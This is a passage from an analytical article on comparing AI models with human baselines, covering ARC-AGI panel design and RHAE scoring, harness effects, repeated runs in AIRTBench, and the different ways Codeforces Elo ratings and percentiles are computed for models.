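The most direct test is of *search*, the effort to generate and check candidate answers, because van Noord and Voors could turn one model's reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 46.5% to 72.5% on the puzzles no one solved, and from 87.4% to 95.3% on those everyone solved. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but reasoning removed about half of the errors on the hard puzzles and over 60% of those on the easy ones. Search therefore helps explain why the model beats people overall, but it doesn't seem to help especially with the puzzles people find hard. Van Noord and Voors inspected those puzzles by hand and found no single cause for the model's success.

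## Testing a recruited panel instead of platform users

Platform users choose their own tasks, quit when they like and may have seen a puzzle before. Researchers who hire people can control most of this. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a good test of how much this control helps, because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, first collected data from site users and then switched to a paid panel.

The computer scientist François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, in 2019. Like its successor, ARC-AGI-2, it is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new input. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small games that ARC Prize calls environments. Each has several levels, and players get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the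 goal by playing.

### From site users to a test center

In July 2025, ARC Prize put three of the games online as a preview. A month later, over 1,200 people had played them more than 3,900 times in total. ARC Prize wanted to use only first runs, but users could play anonymously before logging in, so an account's first run might not have been the person's first. Some people almost certainly replayed games, because 1,200 people playing each game once would make only 3,600 plays. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the foundation excluded these data from its scoring and planned a controlled study instead.

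ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, tested in 90-minute sessions at a center in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 for coming and another $5 for each environment they completed. They had one attempt at each environment and the same information about the available actions as the AI models. Staff never mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing, so nobody could try harder to make a point about AI.

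Testing a recruited panel solves the first-run problem about as well as possible. The three preview games are among the 25 public environments, so a participant could have played them at home beforehand. But participants completed those three in 16 of 33 attempts (48%), compared with 42% for the other public environments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers who hire participants must still decide whom to count. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines an attempt as more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes of play, so someone who gave up after 20 actions doesn't count as having tried. The paper also gives a larger total of 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. That is about six attempts each, although participants got through about nine environments per session on average. The 30-action rule and the exclusion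 of low-effort sessions may each explain part of the gap.

### Pay per solve and the clock

Paying $5 per completed environment gives people a reason to try, but with a 90-minute limit it also gives them a reason to skip hard tasks. Recorded attempts lasted about nine minutes on average, and people completed 42% of the public environments they tried, so starting a new one earned roughly 24 cents a minute. Someone who was stuck and wanted to earn as much as possible would have done better to move on unless they had at least a 24% chance of finishing in the next five minutes.

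A small group of participants behaved as if they had worked this out, cycling quickly through the environments and abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to a misinterpretation of the incentives, and the researchers excluded those sessions. But skipping hard tasks is a sensible response to this pay scheme, and excluding the extreme cases leaves the milder ones in the data. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although staff didn't prompt people to stop until they had played for 20 minutes, so the time limit doesn't explain most of the failures.

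The bonus probably wasn't the main influence on anyone's behavior, since six attempts with a 42% success rate would earn about $13 on top of the $130. Some people will also have kept playing a hard game because they enjoyed it.

In an earlier study of ARC-AGI-1, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), nobody could earn more by skipping tasks, but workers also had little financial reason to persist. The study recruited 1,729 workers online and gave most of them a fixed set of five tasks, with no time limit on each task. Workers earned $10, plus a $1 bonus if they solved one randomly chosen task and described their solution adequately. Of the 946 people in the harder half of the study, 242 left before finishing.

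LeGris and colleagues calculated how much the dropouts could have changed the result. The average worker solved 64.2% of the harder tasks. If everyone who left had failed all their remaining tasks, the average would have been 55.9%, and if they had solved them all, 68.9%. The researchers say both assumptions are unrealistic, but the overall result is similar either way. ARC Prize could do something similar by publishing its results with and without the excluded sessions.

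### What "100% solvable" means

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans". ARC Prize kept an environment only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. The 100% figure is a result of this rule, not an average score, and would be the same even if the typical person did badly.

ARC Prize has published how many people tried each of the 25 public environments and how many completed it. The table shows the easiest, the two hardest and a few in between.

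| Environment | Plays | Completions | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public environments | 342 | 145 | 42% |

In 15 of the 25 public environments, most people failed. One environment, lp85, has far more plays than any other, for no stated reason, and leaving it out raises the overall completion rate to 45%. ARC Prize deliberately made the public environments easier than the 110 private ones, which it uses for official scores and its contest, so the completion rate on the private ones is probably lower.

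Completing an environment is a demanding standard, though. On bp35, which has nine levels, at least eight of the 12 people who failed had completed six or more. The public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026). The panel completed 1,614 levels, about 63% of the roughly 2,540 it would have completed if everyone had finished every level of every game they tried.

The two-person rule is also easier to pass than it may sound. Suppose only one person in ten can solve a certain task. The chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is one minus the chances that none or exactly one does:

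1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.26

So a task that 10% of people can solve would pass 26% of the time, one that 20% can solve would pass 62% of the time, and one that 50% can solve would pass almost always.

The rule gets weaker as more people try a task. With 14 testers, as bp35 had, a task that one person in ten can solve would pass 42% of the time. Developers could also revise and retest environments that failed. A revision may well have fixed something that confused players, but even if it changed nothing, a task with that one-in-ten solve rate would have a 46% chance of passing at least one of two ten-person tests.

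Choosing tasks by their results also inflates the published completion rates. If each person has a 10% chance of solving a task, the tasks that pass a test with ten people have an average of 2.3 solvers, for an apparent completion rate of 23%. If ARC Prize used the same plays to select the environments and to report on them, the completion rates of the hardest ones are probably too high. Testing the selected environments on a second panel would give a fairer estimate.

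The two-person rule is a good way to check that a task makes sense. If two strangers independently work out an unexplained game and complete all its levels, the game is very unlikely to be broken or arbitrary. ARC Prize also used automated tests to check that random play didn't get past the later levels. Because people can solve such a game, a model's failure on it is informative about the model. But the rule can't show that an ordinary person would complete the whole benchmark. With about six recorded attempts per participant, hardly anyone can have tried more than a small part of it.

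### The figures for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The human score for ARC-AGI-1 originally came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved all of them (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). These scores were probably not typical. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the next benchmark, associates scores above 97% with people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

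LeGris and colleagues tested a much broader group on the 400 public evaluation tasks, with about ten people per task.

| Tries allowed | Average worker | Tasks that at least one worker solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The gap between the columns is more than 30 points in every row. Each score in the right-hand column is for a group of about ten people, which gets credit if at least one of them succeeds.

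ARC Prize published both kinds of figure when it launched ARC-AGI-2. The table in ARC Prize (2025) lists a human panel with "at least 2 humans" at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, and the human average at 64.2% and 60%. According to a note, the human results for ARC-AGI-1 are for public tasks, so the 98% is more likely to be the 97.8% from LeGris and colleagues than the score of the one person who got 98% on the private tasks. If so, the row label is wrong for ARC-AGI-1, because the 97.8% figure required only one solver per task.

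The averages in the table aren't quite comparable either. According to the same note, all scores allow two tries, but 64.2% is the average for three. With two tries, the averages would be 60.2% for ARC-AGI-1 and 60% for ARC-AGI-2. That doesn't show the benchmarks are equally hard, because the ARC-AGI-1 figure comes from online workers who were paid a nearly flat rate, while people took the ARC-AGI-2 tests in a conference room and earned $5 for each task they solved.

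The ARC-AGI-2 panel had 407 participants in 515 sessions. Like the later panel, they had 90 minutes and received a show-up fee, here $115 to $150. An attempt meant looking at a task for more than five seconds, a much lower threshold than the 30 actions for ARC-AGI-3. The same panel has produced several different human scores:

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved |
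| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged by task |
| 66% | Test grids solved, out of those attempted |
| 62% | Successful attempts at test grids, including candidates that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 60% | Average in the launch table, for the 120 tasks used to score commercial models |
| About 53% or lower | Outside estimate of the average for the same 120 tasks |

The last figure comes from the chart of solvers per task in the ARC-AGI-2 paper. About 4.8 people solved the average task in that set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that nine or ten people attempted each candidate task, which gives a solve rate of 53% or 48%. This estimate relies on values read off the chart and assumes that the set had the usual number of testers. With eight testers per task, it would match the 60% that ARC Prize gave for the same tasks. The 75% is probably higher because it includes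 training tasks, many of which ARC Prize put in the training set because most people found them easy.

Some candidate tasks had two or more test grids, and the first screening required only that two people solve at least one grid each, so a task could pass even if neither had solved all of it. Chollet and colleagues report that every task in the evaluation sets was later completed by two people, so the final 100% seems to be based on full solutions.

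The 60% average has been less widely reported than the 100% figure. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks benchmarks, gives the average alongside the two-person rule. *ARC-AGI-2*, ARC Prize's page about the benchmark, gives only the 100%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

On the earlier benchmarks, a model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses *relative human action efficiency*, or RHAE, which measures how many actions the model takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts each move or click that affects the game as an action. Reasoning between actions doesn't lower a model's score, however long it takes.

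For each level the model completes:

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the level score is 25%. If the model takes 100 actions, the score is 1%.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with the level number as the weight. In a game with five levels, the last one counts five times as much as the first. Here is an invented example:

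| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 15 and the last column to 4.03, so the game score is 27%, although the model completed four of the five levels. The game score can't be higher than the weighted share of levels completed, so the model could have scored at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it played those four. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

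### From the second-best player to the median

The formula depends on whose actions set the baseline. When the benchmark came out, the baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and a level score could not exceed 100% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026.

It gave two reasons. On at least one level, players could not tell at the start which route was shortest, so one person's lucky guess could set a baseline that others had little chance of matching. The 100% limit also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on most levels still lost points for one slow level. Suppose a player easily beats the baseline on four of five levels but takes 25% more actions than the baseline on level 3. Under the old limit, the game score would be 93%. Under the new limit of 115% per level, the extra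 points from the other four levels make up the loss, and the score is 100%.

ARC Prize takes a benchmark score of 100% to mean that the AI matched or beat the median human baseline on every level. The example shows that this is no longer strictly true.

The new baseline is the median person among those who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the slower of the middle two. With four or five people, this is the person in third place, as ARC Prize illustrates in its documentation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) still describes this baseline and the squared penalty.

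The new rule is more lenient only on levels that at least four people completed, so it makes no difference on the hardest ones. If two or three people completed a level, the median person is the one in second place, who also set the baseline under the old rule. This was the case for the final level, which has the largest weight, in five of the 25 public environments.

ARC Prize estimates that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. This is plausible for the models of the time, which scored below 1%, but less plausible for people. If the second-best player takes 40 actions and the median player 60, the median player's score on that level rises from 44% to 100%. People's average gain could be small only if second-best and median players usually took almost the same number of actions.

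Neither baseline includes people who failed. Suppose ten people try a level. Five complete it in 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions, and five give up. The baseline is 40 actions, the median of those who finished, so a model that takes 40 gets full marks for a result that equals third place out of ten. Only two of the 14 players completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline reflects the top 14% of players.

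As with solve times, people who failed have no figure to include. But if the example ranked them below everyone who finished, the median under ARC Prize's rule would be the person in sixth place, who failed. Leaving out failures matters little on early levels that nearly everyone completes, but it matters more on later ones, where the baseline comes only from people who were good or persistent enough to get that far.

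### The critics and Chollet's replies

Critics objected to the scoring soon after the launch, when the baseline was still the second-best player. A thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *ARC-AGI-3*, which the user lairv posted, includes a list of complaints copied from X. The main ones were that:

- the baseline was a top performer from a group who had signed up to solve puzzles;
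- squaring the ratio made models look worse than they were;
- the humans' 100% and the models' scores below 1% measured different things;
- an AI that played as well as a person would still score below 100%.

Chollet replied in the thread that the testers were ordinary people who were paid $115 to $140 to attend. Many were unemployed or underemployed, whereas other benchmarks often use experts with doctorates. He expected most of the thread's readers to beat the second-best score, which he called very achievable because even the best first run took many more actions than necessary. He defended the formula as a way to discount brute force and reward progress on harder levels.

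His reply about the testers is mostly convincing. Paid members of the public represent ordinary people much better than fans who play on a puzzle site. Still, the testers all had to be free for a 90-minute session in San Francisco and choose to come, and ARC Prize itself calls the group that tried each environment a "small uncontrolled panel". This would matter for estimating the average American's score precisely, but probably not for judging whether untrained people can learn these games.

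The complaint about the second-best player is now largely out of date, except on levels that only two or three people completed. Chollet was probably right that many people could match that player on some levels. But a full score required matching the second-best player on every level, and that could be a different person each time. The median rule makes a full score much easier to reach.

Brute force is a good reason to count actions but a weaker reason to square the ratio. In the preview contest, the winning agent made nearly 350 moves in one game before it learned what it could click. On a level with a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that took 350 would score 3% with the plain ratio and 0.1% with the square, which is very low either way. Squaring takes the most points from a player who needs twice the baseline, whose score falls from 50% to 25%. ARC Prize also defends the square by arguing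 that a plain ratio gives too much credit to clearly inefficient play. That is a legitimate choice, but it means a score of 25% can't be read as a quarter of human ability.

Critics also objected that ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. People had a time limit but no limit on actions. Chollet answered that the cutoff hardly affects scores, and a level completed at that point would be worth only 4%. But players must complete the levels in order, so a model that is slow to learn the controls also loses the chance to do better on later levels.

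Whether human-level play earns 100% now depends partly on how the 1.15 limit is applied. Suppose a model is as efficient as the baseline player overall, with a ratio of 0.8 on half the levels and 1.25 on the other half, and both halves have equal weight. It scores 64% on each level in the first half. In the second half, the documentation limits each level score to 115%, so the average would be about 90%. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can score up to 132%, and the average would be about 98%. However, the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

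An AI that played like the average participant, including those who failed, would score much lower. ARC Prize's table lists how many levels each person completed in the five public environments that exactly ten people tried. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so these counts give an upper limit on what the panel would have scored.

| Environment | Completion rate | Highest possible average score |
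|---|---|---|
| r11l | 100% | 100% |
| ar25 | 50% | 74% |
| vc33 | 60% | 71% |
| ft09 | 40% | 46% |
| ka59 | 30% | 44% |
| Average | 56% | 67% |

So the average person could have scored at most 67% on these five, before any deduction for wasted actions. The average across all the public environments is probably lower, because people completed these five more often than the rest.

The complaint about comparing 100% with less than 1% therefore still applies after the rule change. The 100% is the share of environments that at least two people completed, while the models' figure is an efficiency score with a squared penalty. In March 2026 this mismatch did not affect the conclusion, because models below 1% were far behind the average person on any reasonable scale. It matters once a model scores, say, 70%, which would look like a clear failure next to 100% but could be better than the average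 person's score.

ARC Prize has released the 342 step-by-step replays needed to score each public play with the RHAE formula, counting levels that people failed as zero. The average and spread of those scores would be a human baseline on the same scale as the models' results. Only ARC Prize can do this calculation for the private environments, which decide the official ranking.

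## Scoring the model on the same terms as the users

Even a carefully built human baseline can mislead if the model is tested under different rules from the users. Whoever tests the model decides how many tries it gets, what tools and memory it has, and how to convert its results to a human scale such as a contest rating. These choices can affect whether the model appears ahead of people or behind them.

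### Repeated runs

In AIRTBench, Dawson and colleagues gave most models ten runs at each of the 70 Crucible puzzles, and every run started from scratch. They report two success rates, which can differ widely.

| Model | Puzzles solved at least once | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.4% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Llama 4 | 10.0% | 1.0% |

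Llama 4 succeeded in seven of its 700 runs (1.0%) and solved seven puzzles, so it solved each of them exactly once. GPT-4.5 succeeded in a larger share of its runs than Gemini 2.5 Pro but solved fewer puzzles. One likely reason is that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during the study, so it had fewer attempts at each puzzle, about five.

The first success rate rises with the number of runs. If a model has a chance p of solving a puzzle in one run, its chance of solving it at least once in k runs is:

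1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10%, the chance is 65% in ten runs and over 99% in 50. A researcher can therefore raise this score by paying for more runs, without improving the model.

The human equivalent of "solved at least once" is the share of puzzles that at least one user solved. That share is 100% for the 27 puzzles with human data, of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19, or 70%. The human equivalent of the success rate per run is the completion rate, which averages 45% over the same 27 puzzles. Comparing the 61.4% with that average would compare the model's best run with a typical user's result.

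Users who return to a puzzle for weeks are harder to compare with the model. They remember what failed, and they may have read about the technique in the meantime. Ten fresh runs don't reproduce this, because the model keeps no memory between runs. They are more like ten people with the same training who never talk to each other. A single run is also a long attempt by Crucible's standards, since the median user made 18 submissions in total. The single-run score of 46.9% is therefore the better match for a typical user.

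The closest match for a returning user would be one long run in which the model keeps its notes. This might not have helped the models in AIRTBench much. Their successful runs averaged 19 messages and their failed runs 186. If each step adds two messages, the models usually either succeeded within about ten steps or continued nearly to the 100-step limit.

The 61.4% is still the right figure for some purposes. An attacker who can check automatically whether an attack worked needs only one success, and can tolerate nine failures if runs are cheap.

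A model's score also depends on how many submissions it is allowed. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes entering a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the human limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

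Even when submissions are limited, a model can write any number of solutions before choosing which to submit. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on past Codeforces contests, it allowed ten submissions per problem. For each problem, o3 generated 1,162 candidate solutions, and a learned scoring function ranked them. For one problem, only six of the 1,162 were correct. o3's first submission passed, although ten candidates picked at random would have included a correct one only about 5% of the time.

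Generating many programs and submitting only a few is within the spirit of the contest rules, since people also discard ideas before they submit anything. But no person can write a thousand complete programs during a contest. A result from a system that does this shows what the model can do with a large computing budget, and is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would get from asking once.

### Tools and memory

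ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can affect a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on its unexplained games with two harnesses. The standard one keeps the notes a model chooses to write but discards its hidden reasoning after each step. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
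|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best results, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Picking the best of six settings affects the standard harness's result a lot but the Provider Adapter's very little, since the Provider Adapter's scores are all within about three points of each other.

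ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives models from every company the same minimal interface, which makes their scores easier to compare. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The argument for the Provider Adapter is that it lets the model use the memory features its developer designed. Discarding the reasoning also seems to make the model repeat work. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort setting, and on games Astra solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times as fast.

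The Provider Adapter is better suited than the standard harness to comparing models with people. ARC Prize's human testers could remember their recent thinking but had no scratch pad, whereas the standard harness gives the model written notes and discards its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter is still an imperfect match, because the model's stored reasoning may be far more complete than a person's memory of the last hundred moves.

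With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. That baseline leaves out people who failed, so this is strong evidence that Astra plays more efficiently than even most people who succeed. Astra's score of 62.7% with the standard harness doesn't show that it did worse than ordinary people, since the average participant could have scored at most 67% on five of the easier public games.

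ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

Testing a model without tools can be unfair to it on Codeforces, where human contestants can compile their programs and run the sample inputs before submitting. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues tested models without these tools for LiveCodeBench Pro. They compared 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model had 45 more submissions that failed even the sample inputs than the people did. Many of these failures were presumably mistakes a person would have caught by running the program once.

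Their tests of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, give a rough idea of how much tools and extra tries raise a model's rating. At medium effort and without tools, its rating was 1,793 with one try per problem and 2,334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini with tools and several tries. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that tools account for most of the remaining gap of almost 400 points. This is plausible because a model that can run code can test a fast solution against a slow but reliable one. But they did not run the same test with tools, and the two ratings may also differ in effort setting, choice of contests and scoring method.

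People can't look up the official solution during a contest, but a model with web search that takes the same contest a month later might find it. A fair setup would give the model a compiler and a place to run code, and block access to anything published after the contest began.

### How a contest result becomes a rating

Codeforces gives each contestant an Elo-type rating, which predicts how they will place against others. To give a model a rating, a researcher can work out where its score would have placed it in a past contest, and then find the rating r that predicts that place:

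expected place = 1 + the sum over opponents of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Here r_i is the rating of opponent i, and each term in the sum is the chance that this opponent finishes ahead of the model. The sum is therefore the expected number of opponents ahead of the model. The formula adds 1 because a contestant with nobody ahead is in first place.

If a model rated 1675 competes against three opponents rated 1200, 1500 and 1800, their probabilities of beating it are about 6%, 27% and 67%. These add up to 1, so one opponent is expected to finish ahead of the model, which puts it in second place. A model that comes second therefore gets a rating of about 1675. A model that comes third gets about 1325, the rating at which the probabilities add up to 2.

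A first-place finish doesn't give a finite rating. The opponents' chances of winning would have to sum to zero, but even a very weak opponent has a tiny chance, so a higher rating always fits better. For a last-place finish, a lower rating always fits better.

*CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on two Nvidia models, both print the equation without the 1. In the example, leaving out the 1 would shift every rating by one place.

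| Place | Rating with the 1 | Rating without the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | No finite answer | 1675 |
| Second | 1675 | 1325 |
| Third | 1325 | No finite answer |
| Fourth | No finite answer | No answer at all |

The formula with the added 1 is correct. In *Open Codeforces Rating System*, Mike Mirzayanov (2015) explains the official method and says to add 1 because places start at 1. His printed formula also omitted it at first, and he added it on 1 November 2015, according to the edit history. The later papers may have omitted it only in print and used the correct formula in their code.

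If the code also leaves out the 1, the model's rating comes out too low. The error is at least 120 points for second place and at least 18 for tenth, but probably only a few points for hundredth. It makes little difference to models that finish in the middle of a large field, but it matters for those near the top. Codeforces once had a similar bug, which counted the winner as one of their own opponents. According to Mirzayanov, it significantly raised the rating of the site's top contestant but barely affected most people.

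Codeforces avoids infinite ratings for human winners by combining each result with the contestant's earlier rating. It takes the geometric mean of the contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating at which this mean would be the expected place, and moves the old rating halfway toward it. Suppose a person rated 1500 beats all three opponents in the example. Their expected place was 2.5, and the geometric mean of 2.5 and 1 is about 1.58. A rating of about 1845 gives that expected place, so their new rating is about 1670, before a small adjustment to prevent inflation.

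### Three ways to fit a model's rating

Quan and colleagues, OpenAI, and Zheng, Cheng and colleagues all report ratings on the Codeforces scale, but they calculate them differently.

| | CodeElo | OpenAI | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fit uses | The model's place in each contest | The model's places in all contests together | Which rated problems the model solved |
| Contests or problems | 54 contests, none from Division 1 | 12 contests with Division 1 problems | Codeforces problems from a set of 584 |
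| Tries per problem | 8 | 10 | 1 in the main results |
| Speed | Answers count as almost instant | Median score of people who solved the problem | Ignored |

(Codeforces divides many of its contests by ability, from Division 1 for the strongest contestants to Division 4 for the weakest.)

Quan and colleagues calculate a separate rating for each contest and average them. This is simple, but a single first place would make the average infinite unless the researchers set some limit. OpenAI instead finds the single rating that makes the model's places across all contests most likely, which stays finite unless the model wins every contest. OpenAI also checked its method on human contestants and found that it recovered their known ratings.

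LiveCodeBench Pro estimates a model's rating from the ratings that Codeforces gives to problems, so the model doesn't need a place in the standings. If a model solves a problem rated 1500 and fails one rated 1900, the best fit is 1700, which gives it a 76% chance of solving the first and a 24% chance of solving the second. The method also starts from a *prior*, an assumption about which ratings are plausible before seeing any results. The prior keeps the rating finite even if the model solves every problem, but it also pulls the rating toward the assumed average when there are few problems.

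Speed matters because Codeforces contestants earn more points for solving a problem early. Quan and colleagues assume that models answer within the first minute, so they apply no time penalty. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues call such assumptions unrealistic and estimate that they add 200 to 300 points. OpenAI gives o3 the score of a typical human solver with the same number of failed submissions. It says o3's rating would have been higher if it had used the model's real thinking time on a large enough cluster of computers.

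It can be reasonable either to count the model's speed or to ignore it. A company that needs working code quickly benefits from a fast model, so speed should count. A researcher who wants to know which problems the model can solve should leave speed out, because thinking time depends partly on how many processors the developer uses.

Quan and colleagues are right that their average is less noisy than an official rating, but they overstate the difference by treating an official rating as no steadier than a single contest result. Codeforces user rng_58 points out that the latest contest contributes only about 25% of a person's new rating. If the person's ability stays the same, that makes the rating about as steady as an average of seven contests. An average of 54 contests is steadier, and it suits a model because a model doesn't improve between contests as a person might.

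### Which users the percentile covers

Developers often translate a rating into a percentile, and the percentile again depends on which users they count. Quan and colleagues use all public user ratings on Codeforces in November 2024. OpenAI uses the site's leaderboard of active participants but doesn't define "active" in its paper.

| Rating | Percentile among all rated users | Percentile among active participants |
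|---|---|---|
| 808 (GPT-4o) | 31st | 11th |
| 1258 (o1-preview) | 63rd | 62nd |
| 1673 (o1) | 92nd | 89th |
| 2092 (o1-ioi with a simple filter) | 98th | 96th |
| 2214 (o1-ioi with its full strategy) | 99th | 98th |

The ratings and the last column come from OpenAI, and the middle column uses Quan and colleagues' table. The choice of users makes the largest difference for GPT-4o, which beat almost a third of all rated users but only about a tenth of active ones. The list of all rated users probably includes many people who entered a contest or two, did badly and never returned.

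For strong models, the percentiles look almost the same but can give different impressions. A rating of 2092 is in the top 2% of all rated users and the top 4% of active ones, so counting only active users doubles the share of people ahead of the model.

LiveCodeBench Pro gives percentiles among "all human contestants", and they are close to those of Quan and colleagues. For example, a rating of 1442 is in the top 18% in both. The two benchmarks therefore probably count much the same people, so comparing their percentiles with each other is safer than comparing either set with OpenAI's.

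The highest rating in OpenAI's paper is 2724, for an early version of o3. In February 2025, this put o3 in the 99.8th percentile and among the top 200 active participants. In mid-2025, LiveCodeBench Pro found that no model solved any of its hard problems. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither result shows where they stand in programming contests at the end of 2026. A current rating would have to come from new contests. The choice of fitting method will matter more for models that win or nearly win those contests, because few people are left above them to compare them with.

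### How much a rating can move

*When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's rating depends on the test conditions. The researchers assembled 37 Codeforces contests from 2025 and tested five models on eight of them, two from each division.

| What changed | Largest shift | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of correct and failed submissions | 394 points | Qwen3 235B |
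| Contest division | 1,122 points | DeepSeek v3.1 |
| Repeating the same eight contests | 349 points | MiniMax-M2 |

These are the largest shifts, not typical ones. The test may also have accepted some wrong answers, because Codeforces keeps its test cases hidden and the researchers used a language model to generate most of their own. Such errors could make the ratings too high, but they are less likely to explain the differences between conditions.

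*Submission order* matters because a failed submission lowers the score only if the contestant later solves the problem. If a model writes nine solutions and one is correct, the researcher can count the correct one as the first submission, with no penalty, or as the last, with eight penalties. For DeepSeek v3.1, using the best order instead of the worst raised the rating by an average of 17 points with three solutions per problem and 70 points with nine. The 394 points came from one contest.

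Wang, Lee and colleagues avoid this choice by averaging over all possible orders. If k of N solutions are correct, the expected number of failures before the first success is (N − k)/(k + 1). With eight solutions, this is 3.5 if one is correct and 0.8 if four are. A researcher could also submit the solutions in the order the model produced them, which is closer to what a person does.

A model's rating can differ greatly between *divisions*, although in theory the division should not matter much because the formula allows for the strength of the opponents. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, which is meant for beginners. Quan and colleagues also found a large difference for OpenAI's o1-mini, which had a rating of 1,906 in Division 3 and 1,197 in combined contests for Divisions 1 and 2.

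Part of the reason may be that ratings from easy contests are capped. In Wang, Lee and colleagues' results, a model that placed first among 28,033 contestants in a Division 4 contest got a rating of only 1,522. In one Division 2 contest, their larger model placed first and their smaller one 170th, but both got 2,200. The formula can't give the same rating for two different places, so the calculation must have had a limit that the paper doesn't describe. The smaller model also solved nothing in three Division 1 contests but still got ratings between 938 and 982.

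*When Elo Lies* reports results that suggest a similar ceiling. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both averaged exactly 1,500.5 in Division 4, although Kimi K2 averaged 2,388.5 in Division 1. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged far less than 1,500.5 in Division 4, so a ceiling can explain only part of its gap between divisions. Still, a strong model tested mostly on easy contests may get a low rating even if it wins them all.

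*Repeated runs* produce different ratings because a model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 over the eight contests in its first run and 1,483 in its third, while Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of each other. The difference can be much larger in a single contest. DeepSeek v3.1's rating for one Division 1 contest differed by 1,348 points between a run in which it solved one problem and a run in which it solved none.

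Zheng, Dong and colleagues begin with a real example of such a discrepancy. The Chinese company DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its R1 model, and a later report gave 1,530 for the same version. The researchers suspect that the test conditions differed but don't identify which conditions changed. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2,029 would finish ahead of one rated 1,530 about 95% of the time.

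In Quan and colleagues' table, the first rating is in the 98th percentile of all rated users and the second is in the 87th, so the share of users ahead of R1 rises from about 2% to about 13%. LiveCodeBench Pro, which gave R1 one try per problem and ignored speed, rated it 1,442, with 18% of contestants ahead.

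## Comparing people and models over time

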